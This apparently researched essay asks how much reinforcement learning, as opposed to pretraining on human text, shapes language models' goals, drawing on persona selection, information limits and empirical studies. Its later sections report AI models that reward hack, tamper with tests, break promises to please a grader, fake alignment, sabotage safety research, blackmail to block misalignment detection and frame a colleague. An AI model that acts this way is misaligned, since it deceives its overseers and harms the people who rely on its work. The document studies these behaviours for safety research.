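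This is good news if an honest solution and a cheat both pass the tests, because RL then does little to move the model away from the honest habit it began with. But Shenfeld and colleagues compare solutions with equal reward. If the cheat passes more often, as tampering does in the example, the preference for nearby solutions may only delay it. How far RL has moved actual models has to be measured. The argument so far also treats the prior as a list of probabilities and leaves out how human text shapes them.

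### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) is an influential account of what a model learns from text, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AIs from stories, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They say the idea predates their paper.

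The formal version of *the persona selection model* resembles Korbak's formula. Pretraining leaves a probability distribution over possible Assistants. Each training example raises the probability of characters who would have given that response and lowers the probability of the others. Suppose the distribution starts with a 99 per cent probability of a careful Assistant, which puts a security flaw in its code 0.1 per cent of the time, and a 1 per cent probability of a malicious one, which does so 20 per cent of the time. After one training example of flawed code, the probability of the malicious Assistant rises to 67 per cent. If the user had asked for flawed code as a demonstration, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, and the probability would stay near 1 per cent.

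The numbers here are invented, but experiments have shown the effect. Marks and colleagues cite one in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, after which it also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Rewording the training prompts to ask for the insecure code prevented this. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

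The coding agent's three options are therefore not independent. If RL rewards the shortcut, it may also make the Assistant more like someone who takes shortcuts, and such a person is more likely to tamper. Tampering could then become more common before any attempt at it has earned a reward. The human-text prior makes this possible because its characters link behaviours that are rewarded separately, whereas AlphaZero had no such characters to draw on.

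If the persona selection model is right, later training starts with characters learned from human text, so an AI's goals are not a random draw from all possible goals. This would weaken the strict counting argument. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognizable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which would make problems easier to look for.

But they don't claim that the Assistant explains everything a model does. They describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a neutral simulator, like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own aims that uses the Assistant as a mask. They lean away from the shoggoth because reusing a learned character is a simpler way to fit the training data than developing new goal-directed behaviour. But they cite self-taught chess and Go programs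 as proof that RL can produce such behaviour without any characters to reuse, and they allow that much more RL might do the same in a language model.

### Knowing human values and acting on them

A more optimistic view is that language models already understand human values well enough for developers to give them those values. A model trained on novels, court judgments and arguments about ethics has detailed concepts of fairness and kindness. On this view, developers only have to train it to play a character who cares about being fair and kind. If this view is right, Bostrom's reason for expecting simple goals no longer holds.

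There is some evidence that developers can reach such concepts. Marks and colleagues report that a network has internal features that respond to secrecy or sycophancy in ordinary text, and that strengthening these features makes the Assistant secretive or sycophantic. The network seems to use the same concepts for the Assistant's character as for people described in text. This supports one of the optimists' important points, that nobody has to define honesty in code any more.

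Pretraining on human text makes concepts of bad behaviour just as available to a model as concepts of good behaviour. Marks and colleagues give a sample from a Claude model that had received only pretraining. In the story's opening, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances. To do this, it had to represent what David owed Linda as well as why he let her down. A model needs to understand loyalty to portray either a good friend or a bad one, so that understanding alone doesn't tell us which of the two the model will act like.

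The optimistic view is therefore a good answer to the worry that a machine would misunderstand what people want, but a weaker answer to Cotra's worry, in which the model understands what they want and deception earns more reward. In terms of the formula, a model that understands human values is able to behave well, and training on good examples makes it probable that it will. The final share of good behaviour still depends on how much reward it earns relative to the alternatives.

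### Yudkowsky's actress

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) challenges the idea that a network trained on human text must be human-like inside. He argues that predicting a person is generally harder than being one. For example, a person can write a product followed by its two prime factors by choosing the primes and multiplying them, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes. A scientist writes up the results of an experiment after seeing them, while the model has to predict them. The model also has to predict which mistakes a writer will make, which is harder than making them.

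His main comparison is with an actress who knows a man so well that she can predict his errors and perform them on stage, without being as error-prone herself. He adds that a person who predicts how to chip a flint handaxe doesn't do it by resembling a handaxe. He would be surprised if a GPT model (the family behind ChatGPT) came to think as humans do, because predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human.

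One reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* says the post conflates two claims. Nobody disputes that the training task is prediction, but it doesn't follow that the trained network is essentially a predictor. The commenter compares this with Turner's essay on reward, and the parallel is a good one, because low prediction error needn't become a network's goal any more than reward does. Another reply, under a second copy of the post, says that people use "GPT" for two different things, and that one of them really is a simulator, because repeatedly sampling the next token from a predictor produces a continuing character.

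Other critics object to the claim that the task is "harder than being an actual human". Humans also face tasks that no human does perfectly, so the comparison needs a standard of performance. Yudkowsky confirmed a milder reading, that the task is harder than doing it as well as a human does. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next sensation, and that this description tells us little about what either of them thinks or wants.

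The argument about ability remains strong. Imitating human text doesn't limit a model to human skill, because improving its predictions still lowers its error beyond that level. The argument that a model would think unlike a human is weaker, although a network could well produce human-like text by unfamiliar means. The arguments show very little about a model's goals. The actress comparison is a reason to worry only if the model has goals that the character it plays doesn't, and nothing in the handaxe or prime-number examples suggests that a predictor has goals of its own.

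Marks and colleagues have some evidence about the actress. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest. They see this as evidence against a strong version of the shoggoth, since the network shows no sign of pursuing anything outside the conversation. A second test is harder to interpret. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless dice problem (heads) and a plan to poison a city's water (tails). The model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's, and it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before later training, the model gave heads and tails roughly equal chances across many versions of the test. The trained model was applying the Assistant's preferences, rather than different ones,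 even when it wrote the user's words.

The persona selection model therefore still explains ordinary behaviour, despite Yudkowsky's objection. It is less reliable for situations unlike anything in the text, where the experiment with the silent teacher suggests that a predictor could behave in ways that no plausible person would.

### Drives that come from the text

People in books and on the internet fear death, want promotion and take revenge, and a network that learns to predict them learns these motives too, before anyone gives it a task. This weakens the AI Frontiers argument that the human-like goals of language models are a reason to doubt instrumental convergence. Marks and colleagues warn that a model that represents the Assistant as a person forced to work without consent may portray the Assistant as resenting its developer.

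The text also includes stories about AI, and many of the AI characters are poor role models, such as HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001*. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training encouraged this goal. The goal probably came from discussions of the same arguments that this example seems to confirm. Because the unfinished sentence strongly led the model to name a secret goal, the completion is weak evidence of what the model would do otherwise.

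Better evidence comes from a study by Tice and colleagues that Marks and colleagues cite. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. In the formula, making an action k times as probable in the starting model has the same effect as adding β × log k to its reward. If stories made resisting shutdown 1,000 times as likely, that would be worth 0.69 of reward at β = 0.1 but only 0.14 at β = 0.02, so what the text says about AI matters most when RL is light.

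A fear of death copied from people is different from the drive that Omohundro described. His chess robot would have no reason to resist shutdown if a successor were going to play more games in its place. A character that fears death as people do might resist anyway. Developers could remove the copied fear with better role models, but the system would still have an instrumental reason to resist if it planned consistently towards a goal that shutdown would prevent.

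Human text also contains many examples of restraint. Most people retire without a fight, hand their work over to colleagues and obey rules they dislike, and Thorstad's reasons for not robbing a bank are common in writing. Some of the restraints an AI needs are rarer in human text. Marks and colleagues mention comfort with being switched off or modified, which few fictional characters have. They recommend writing new material that shows it.

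Ordinary human restraint may also not be enough. A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that people are fairly well-aligned, yet dangerous to one another because they compete for scarce resources. Human-like AIs could compete with humanity in the same way. The commentary proposes giving capable systems rights to own property and make contracts, so that they gain more from cooperation than from force, but this would do little about a system that aims only to make its tests pass.

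The prior from human text thus supplies some drives and some reasons to resist them, but leaves Bostrom's instrumental argument in place. Unlike AlphaZero, a coding agent has been trained on text about shutdown before its first RL update. That training also includes text about engineers who leave careful notes for whoever takes over, and in most contexts the agent is probably more likely to do the same than to resist shutdown. But if only finished work earns a reward, and the agent can sometimes finish by blocking the shutdown, RL will favour blocking it.

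## How far reinforcement learning moves today's models from human text

In July 2026, Byrnes argued that language models still owe far more of their ability to imitative learning than to RL. He accepts that RLVR matters, since companies pay for it because it works. If he is right, the human-text prior is still the main influence on what a model can do. It might have less influence on what the model tries to do, because a model can get its knowledge from human text and some of its goals from RL.

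### The share of compute

Developers publish little about how much of their training is RL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. They add that OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1, its first reasoning model, to o3, and that xAI's grew similarly from Grok 3 to Grok 4. At Grok 4's launch in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which the model's RL compute roughly equalled its pretraining compute. In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level but were probably close.

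The later numbers are less well supported. Byrnes guesses that RLVR accounts for 20 per cent of training compute, but says it could be over 50 per cent for all he knows. The 20 per cent figure came from a commenter, who got it by asking an AI system.

### How much a reward can teach

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord mainly argues that a model can learn far less from an hour of RL than from an hour of pretraining. He compares the two in bits per token. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so an untrained network could learn at most about 16 bits from each token of text. Most tokens become fairly predictable once the network has learned some language, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

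In RL with a pass-or-fail check, the model gets at most one bit of information per episode, however long the episode is. If it writes 10,000 tokens before the check, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that the longest agent tasks take about a million tokens, which lowers the limit to 0.000001 bits per token. Pretraining therefore provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token.

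An episode provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. In general the expected information is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the chance of success. This gives 0.72 bits at 20 or 80 per cent but only 0.08 bits at 1 per cent, which is one reason to choose problems in the range that Lambert describes.

Byrnes concludes from estimates of this kind that even if RLVR uses half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information. He adds that it would also make only 0.01 per cent of the changes to the weights, unless the learning rates are very different. The claim about weights is less secure, because in the REINFORCE formula a single reward changes the probability of every token in the episode, so an update can be large even if it carries very little information.

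Ord notes that his figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Developers can raise the limit for RL by giving partial credit. Information also varies in value. Whether a program works, for example, matters much more than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

AlphaZero did not have this shortage of information. A commenter on a post about the same arithmetic by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the network got hundreds of bits per game from imitating its own search, compared with about one from the result alone. So the standard example of RL from scratch learned from a much richer signal than a coding agent gets from its tests.

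Beren Millidge tries to explain why RL improves language models so fast if it supplies so little information. He says that ten updates can be enough for a strong gain, which would be almost impossible in pretraining. He argues that most of the information in pretraining is irrelevant to the task, while the single bit from a reward is directly relevant. A pretrained model needs only a small change in a very precise direction, while RL from scratch has to supply everything, including the basic concepts.

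Millidge also says that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than RL, which he takes as evidence that the objective causes the difference. *RL in Name Only?* found little difference between fine-tuning and RL, but its experiments used failed attempts as well as successful ones. Byrnes sees no conflict between his argument and Millidge's. The disagreement is over what a small but precise change can do, and Millidge notes that a small change to a large model's weights can change its behaviour a lot.

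This matters most for goals. A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that most of what pretraining teaches, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, is irrelevant to whether a model is safe. Goals and general habits of reasoning might take very little information to specify. Picking out one concept from a million takes about 20 bits, as calculated in the discussion of Carlsmith. An RL run with 100,000 episodes can supply up to 100,000 bits, so Ord's limit easily allows RL to change a goal, but this doesn't show that the bits are used that way. Byrnes agrees with much of the objection but maintains that pretraining shapes goals too.

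### What the base model could already do

Experiments can test the related claim that RL only brings out abilities a model gained in pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. With k = 1 it measures how reliable a model is, and with a large k it shows which problems the model can solve at all.

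One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition problems without a KL penalty, then tested it on those problems and on 821 others from the same collection. The numbers are percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Other problems, 1 attempt | Other problems, 256 attempts |
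|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

RL made the model much more reliable but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve. After step 150, the model improved mostly on the training problems, and these gains carried over only weakly to other problems.

Given many attempts, a Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Programming results were similar, though in a published list of 51 problems the RL-trained model solved one that its starting model did not. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard school-level problems and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain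 the results.

Yue and colleagues attribute the difference from AlphaGo Zero to the number of possible actions. A language model can write so many texts that RL needs the pretrained prior to find any reward, but the same prior keeps the model from trying anything very unusual. They contrast RL with distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's reasoning. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed clearly ahead of its base model even when both had many attempts.

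These are modest runs on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the models could not act, see the result and try again. Byrnes cites the study in support of his view but for this reason warns against relying on it too heavily.

Pass@256 can also miss large changes in how often a model does something, and these matter a great deal for safety. A model that does something 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of doing it at least once in 256 attempts, so RL could raise that rate from 1 per cent to 90 and pass@256 would hardly change. Such an increase matters little for whether RL creates new abilities, but it would make a coding agent that rarely tampers with its tests do so most of the time.

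### Twenty steps in a row

In *ProRL* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Yue's group. They trained for longer and report that RL found solutions "entirely absent in base models", including for tasks where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. Byrnes doubts that they proved this, because their graphs stop at 256 attempts and a base model might need far more to succeed.

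He explains this with a task that requires 20 correct steps in a row. If the base model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time, it completes the task with probability 10⁻²⁰. At a billion attempts per second, one success would take about 3,000 years on average. If RL raises the chance at each step to 95 per cent, the model completes the task about 36 per cent of the time. The base model therefore appears to lack the ability completely, even though it could already do every step some of the time.

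A model couldn't learn this through RL on the full task alone, because no attempt would earn a reward. It could learn from partial credit or from shorter tasks, since it would complete a task with two such steps once in 100 attempts. So RL can teach a model a long plan that the base model would never produce, provided there are rewards along the way.

Byrnes wouldn't call the result a new solution. He measures each stage by how much it raises the probability of success, with one bit for every doubling. Reinforcement learning that raises success on each step from 10 to 95 per cent adds about 3.2 bits per step, or 65 bits over the whole task. If a random network would take each step correctly once in 10 billion attempts, pretraining added about 30 bits per step, or 600 in total, far more than reinforcement learning added.

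This division of credit is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the plan is new in a sense that matters for risk. Most plans consist of familiar steps. An agent that finds the scoring program, reads it, changes one line and deletes the log does four things that programmers do every day. If the base model would almost never combine them for that purpose, an agent that does so reliably is behaving in a new way. The prior still helps an overseer, because people would recognize each step.

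### Choosing when to use each move

Research on models' internal activity supports the idea that RL mainly changes which familiar step a model takes. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a version trained to reason at length. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into between 5 and 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that makes the model perform that step.

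They then built a hybrid in which the base model generated the text, but wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determined which move to push the base model towards. For the four models trained only with RL, this closed about 76 per cent of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model, although the pushes affected only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. When they chose the kind of move at random, the hybrid closed 20 to 28 per cent of the gap in the two pairs they tested. For four models trained by distillation, the full method closed only 11 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues infer that RL mostly teaches a model when to use moves it already has, while distillation gives it new ones.

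The average of 76 per cent combines very different results. The method recovered about 88 per cent of the gap on average for the two smaller RL models and about 65 per cent for the two larger ones. For the largest, on one set of harder mathematics problems, it recovered only 49 per cent, so the hybrid lacked about half of what RL had added. It recovered only about 20 per cent for one further model, QwQ-32B, which had supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples and then RL. Commercial models also normally have both kinds of training, so they may resemble QwQ more than the models that fit the theory best. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also be worse at capturing what distillation changes.

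Distillation makes it harder to separate imitation from RL. If a company trains one model with RL and then trains a second on the first model's reasoning, the second learns by imitation, but the reasoning it imitates is partly a product of RL. A model can therefore have had very little RL of its own and still produce text that differs somewhat from human text. Byrnes counts this kind of distillation as RL.

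*Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares the probabilities that a base model and its RLVR-trained version give to every possible next token. These probabilities are almost identical at more than 80 per cent of positions, and in some cases more than 98 per cent, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning changes them at many more positions. But one of the less constrained RL recipes could overturn predictions to which the base model had given fairly high probability.

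A small share of tokens can still contain most of the decisions. In a 10,000-token episode, 2 per cent is 200 positions, enough for an agent to choose a different plan many times. If the word after "the test still fails, so I will" changes from "debug" to "delete", everything the agent does next may be different, even if both models' predictions, given the same text, match for nearly every later token.

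These experiments use open models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They are good evidence that moderate amounts of RL reuse what models learned in pretraining, but weaker evidence about models whose developers used as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

### Reasoning that people can still read

Byrnes's one argument that does apply to the leading models is that people can still read their chains of thought, the reasoning the models write before answering. RLVR usually rewards only the result, so nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning readable. He would expect enough RL to make it drift towards strings of tokens that help the model but are meaningless to people. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has joked that you can tell RL has worked properly when the model stops thinking in English. Current models' reasoning can be strange, but it is much closer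 to ordinary language than to random tokens, and Byrnes takes this as a sign that imitation still dominates.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in the opposite direction, that because models get most of their abilities from imitation, their reasoning should stay readable for some time. The two arguments are consistent, but they can't both count as evidence, because each assumes the other's conclusion.

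Several commenters think readable reasoning is weaker evidence than Byrnes suggests. They argue that a language model has to write its intermediate results in tokens, and that language is the medium it handles best. It could learn new ways of judging which idea to pursue and still write in English, much as a mathematician can have an insight without words and then explain it in familiar terms. Byrnes replies that if a teenager takes a first course in number theory and later becomes an expert, her adult notes will be incomprehensible to her younger self. He accepts that RL may have taught models some new concepts, but he doesn't think it could have changed them as completely as those years of study changed her and still left their reasoning so easy to follow.

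His reply works for abilities, where a large change would probably bring new concepts, but a model's goals can change without new concepts. For example, a model can think "I can pass by editing the scoring program" in ordinary English, and if it learned to think this way often, its output would still look close to human text.

### What more RL buys

If RL has so far made only a modest difference to what models can do, more of it might make a larger one. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring how success grows with RL compute. They fit the results with

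R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the initial success rate, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model makes 75 per cent of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 90 per cent at nine times C_mid.

In their longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000. That run had about 3.5 times as many training steps as ProRL. The curve flattens, as we would expect if the base model limits what RL can do, but the base model doesn't set the ceiling alone. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The starting model matters too. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM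 Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, reports that a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. Each curve also holds only for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so it doesn't show what happens when developers keep adding new tasks.

Ord expected cost to limit how far RL could be scaled. From OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, he estimated in October 2025 that raising the success rate on a mathematics competition from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute. Such increases were affordable while RL was a tiny part of training. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. The estimate assumes that RL methods don't become more efficient, and Khatri's group found large differences between the methods already in use.

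Both estimates measure how often a model passes a check, not what goals it has. The coding agent's pass rate would rise whether it learned to fix more bugs or to tamper with the scoring program more often. A flattened curve doesn't show that the agent has stopped changing either, because an agent that already passes nearly every test can still change how it passes them.

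## What models trained with more reinforcement learning do in tests and incidents

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early RL agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The agent stopped racing and instead turned in a wide circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

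*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected about 60 examples of such reward hacking. In one, an agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block upside down. Reward hacking also occurred when human ratings replaced a programmed reward. An agent trained on such ratings held a robot hand between the camera and an object, which made it look as if the hand had grasped the object.

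Turner noted that training had directly rewarded the boat's circling, so the case doesn't show whether the agent was aiming for points. Krakovna and colleagues add that the points for targets made circling the best policy under the agent's reward. An agent aiming for points would therefore have circled too.

One of the remedies OpenAI suggested was to start from human demonstrations. Nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race, so an agent that copied them would try too. Language models start from a vast number of human examples, yet those trained with a lot of RL also exploit flaws in how they are scored.

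### Three explanations for the same cheat

Suppose a coding agent edits the tests instead of fixing the bug. It may be aiming at reward, meaning it has some idea of what scores it and does whatever it expects to score well. It may be repeating a habit that training rewarded, without regard to the score. Or, under the persona selection model, it may be playing a character from human text who would do this, such as a careless contractor.

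The agent's written reasoning is often not enough to show whether it is pursuing an aim. When it writes "I need to satisfy the grader", it may be expressing an aim, repeating a phrase that often came before successful answers in training, or writing a line that suits the character it is playing. Experiments can provide better evidence by changing one thing and checking whether the behaviour changes with it.

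| Explanation | If the model comes to believe that the grader wants something else | If developers present the same cheat as acceptable during training |
|---|---|---|
| It aims at reward | It does what it now expects to score well | It should make little difference |
| It repeats a rewarded habit | The habit continues, at least at first | It makes little difference, unless the habit becomes tied to the instruction |
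| It plays a character | It depends on whether that character would care | It can change which character the model becomes |

The explanations can overlap. If RL rewards a habit of working out what the grader wants and then doing it, that habit is hard to distinguish from a goal. A model may also have learned from human text that clever AIs chase reward, and may be playing that character.

### Instrumental answers during one training run

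Comparing two finished models is a poor way to measure the effects of RL, because the models usually differ in many other ways. A better method is to compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) compares 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters.

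They used InstrumentalEval, a benchmark by He and colleagues with 76 tasks on themes such as evading shutdown, self-replication and strategically appearing aligned. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental reasoning, and answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

| Checkpoint | Instrumental answers out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25% |
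| After preference training, before RLVR | 29 | 38% |
| RLVR step 200 | 35 | 46% |
| RLVR step 600 | 24 | 32% |
| RLVR step 1,375 | 13 | 17% |
| Final model | 9 | 12% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as an early rise followed by a fall, but more than half of the rise came before RLVR began, during direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Between steps 50 and 450, every checkpoint except the one at step 200 gave between 26 and 31 instrumental answers, close to the 29 before RLVR. The peak at step 200 is also the least reliable measurement. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers there, barely above the 50 per cent expected if both had guessed at random.

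The fall is better supported. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 tasks changed from instrumental to not instrumental and 3 changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 2 per cent of the time. The judges agreed on 88 per cent of the final model's answers. The rate also fell in a version with 32 billion parameters, from 36 to 22 per cent. Alparslan and colleagues found that prompts with harmful wording did not explain the pattern.

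The researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, which could exaggerate the fall. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, fewer of their responses may have reached the part of the answer that a judge would mark. The benchmark also measures what a model writes about shutdown or copying itself, not what it does when it has tools.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) instead tests how agents act, using seven command-line scenarios. Instrumental behaviour was rare and depended on whether it was useful for the task. That dependence is what one would expect if Bostrom's argument is right, but according to the paper, such behaviour doesn't reveal the agent's goals or confirm his thesis.

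The OLMo result is evidence against the simple claim that more RL makes a language model more inclined to seek power. It doesn't test whether the model aims at reward, because none of the answers earned reward. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that RLVR may have narrowed the model's behaviour around the kinds of reasoning that the automatic checks rewarded. That would fit the habit explanation, since a model learning to solve mathematics problems gets little practice at avoiding shutdown.

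### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims at reward behaves like one that does what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This definition is broader than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, and includes a model that seeks approval only to protect some other goal.

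They changed the beliefs by training models on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that treat a false claim as true. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers one way of building lists in Python while users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use the first style, the measure is

logit R (grader prefers it, users don't) − logit R (users prefer it, grader doesn't),

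where logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. Both preferences have to appear in the documents because of a problem that turned up in early trials. A model that learned only one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

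They then tested a choice with moral weight, in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then finds that it can finish the coding task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. The last column gives the ratio of the odds of breaking the promise under the two beliefs.

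| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The 87 per cent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so the documents in that case did little to make the model more dishonest. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model can falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

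Training had never rewarded the model for following an invented rule about Python style, so a narrow habit can't explain these results. The model had to recall what the grader supposedly wanted and apply it to a new task. A character from human text, such as an AI that thinks it is in training, could do that. But all four checkpoints had the same pretraining, so this explanation works only if RL strengthened that character during the run. This study is the best support here for the idea that RL can make a language model care about its score.

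This evidence still falls short of Turner's test, which is whether a system would take reward without completing the task. In the promise test, the grader that tempts the model rewards a finished task. In the Python test, the model finishes the task either way and only the style changes. One transcript comes closer. A user asks for an odd number, a note says that the grader rewards even ones, and a checkpoint from late in training answers with an even number. Højmark and colleagues say they picked their example transcripts by hand, so this one shows that such a choice can occur but not how often.

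The rise was clear on only two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. It might also have occurred because late checkpoints absorb the documents better, or because they reason for longer and so recall them more often. The researchers examined these possibilities and think they don't account for the results. The changes were small in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which supports their view. They also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that model.

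Models can also recognize that someone is testing them. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between user and grader as a trap and submitted the code that users preferred, so a model that looks honest in a test may be trying to please an evaluator. The study cites 2025 work by Schoen and colleagues in which training against misbehaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

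Højmark and colleagues also used the method on models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15. The models had learned particular reward hacks, but they also became more sensitive to what a grader wanted on ordinary tasks.

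### When a learned cheat spreads to other behaviour

Learning to reward hack can also lead to behaviour unrelated to scores. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to reward hack in programming tasks also sabotaged safety research, pretended to be aligned and reasoned about harmful goals. This resembles the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues, but these models learned to cheat through RL rather than from examples that someone had chosen.

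In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that a correct solution would fail, and included hints about how to pass anyway. After 24 training steps with four problems each, the models that learned to cheat did so in nearly all attempts. They then put these models in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misalignment. In another, it could expand its own role at a trading firm by framing a human colleague for breaking the law.

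The models that had learned to cheat behaved clearly worse than before, but models trained with RL on the same problems with the loopholes closed did not. OLMo had more than 1,375 steps of RLVR and ended with fewer instrumental answers, whereas one of the models that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned after 24 steps. The models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but what RL rewards evidently can matter more than how much RL a model gets.

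The character explanation better accounts for why a model would frame a colleague, because under the persona selection model, rewarding one dishonest act can lead to others. Neither a desire for reward nor a habit of cheating on tests directly explains the framing.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the cheat is acceptable. Jose and Stastny used the same idea, and one of their prompts includes "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model still learned to cheat, but it scored about the same on tests of wider misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Only the meaning of the cheating had changed, as when Betley and colleagues reworded their prompts to ask for insecure code.

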